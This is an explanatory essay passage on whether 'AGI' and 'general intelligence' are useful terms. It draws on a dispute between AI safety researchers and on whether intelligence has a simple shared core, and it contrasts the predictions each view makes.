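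People who argue about AI already do this with related words. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the shift from game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero to language models "continuous". This baffled Byrnes, who considers the two wildly different when it comes to making AI safe. Greenblatt explained that progress can be continuous in speed while the systems differ in other important ways. A reader suggested that they stop using the word, and Greenblatt agreed that this was a good approach to such disputes.

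One reason to keep the term "AGI" is that a replacement would soon have the same problems. "Superhuman adaptable intelligence" also needs a list of useful tasks, and companies could use it in advertisements just as easily. Old contracts, forecasts and surveys would still use "AGI", and readers would still have to work out what it means in each one. The term is also still useful for naming an area of research.

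A more interesting argument for keeping the term "general intelligence" depends on how intelligence works. Some words pick out things that share a hidden structure. All gold has the same kind of atom, which explains why it is dense, soft and slow to tarnish, so a chemist who has checked a few of these properties can predict the others. Weeds share only the fact that gardeners don't want them, so you can't predict much about a plant's roots from knowing it is a weed. If "general intelligence" is like "gold", the term is worth keeping, because a system with the hidden structure will have many abilities that nobody has tested yet.

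Byrnes believes there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that people have and language models lack. His main evidence is that the human brain can learn much more than a chimpanzee's, although its design has to fit in a rather small genome and has changed little since the two lineages split. He expects someone to discover a kind of AI that works in a similar way, and thinks language models will never be able to found and run a large company by themselves. Others suspect that there are many ways of processing information, each general in some respects and limited in others, with no sharp line between the general ones and the rest. Some of Byrnes's readers reply that the brain is far from simple, or that existing machine learning already captures much of what the cortex does.

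Nobody knows whether general intelligence has a core, but the two views lead to different expectations. If there is a core, abilities should tend to appear together, and a system without it should keep failing in ways that more training doesn't fix. If there isn't, abilities should appear one at a time, in an order that depends on data and money, and there will be no more precise answer to when AI became general than to when a village became a town. Someone who insists that a machine either is or is not "really" general is usually assuming there is a core, so it is useful to ask which untested abilities they expect the machine to have.
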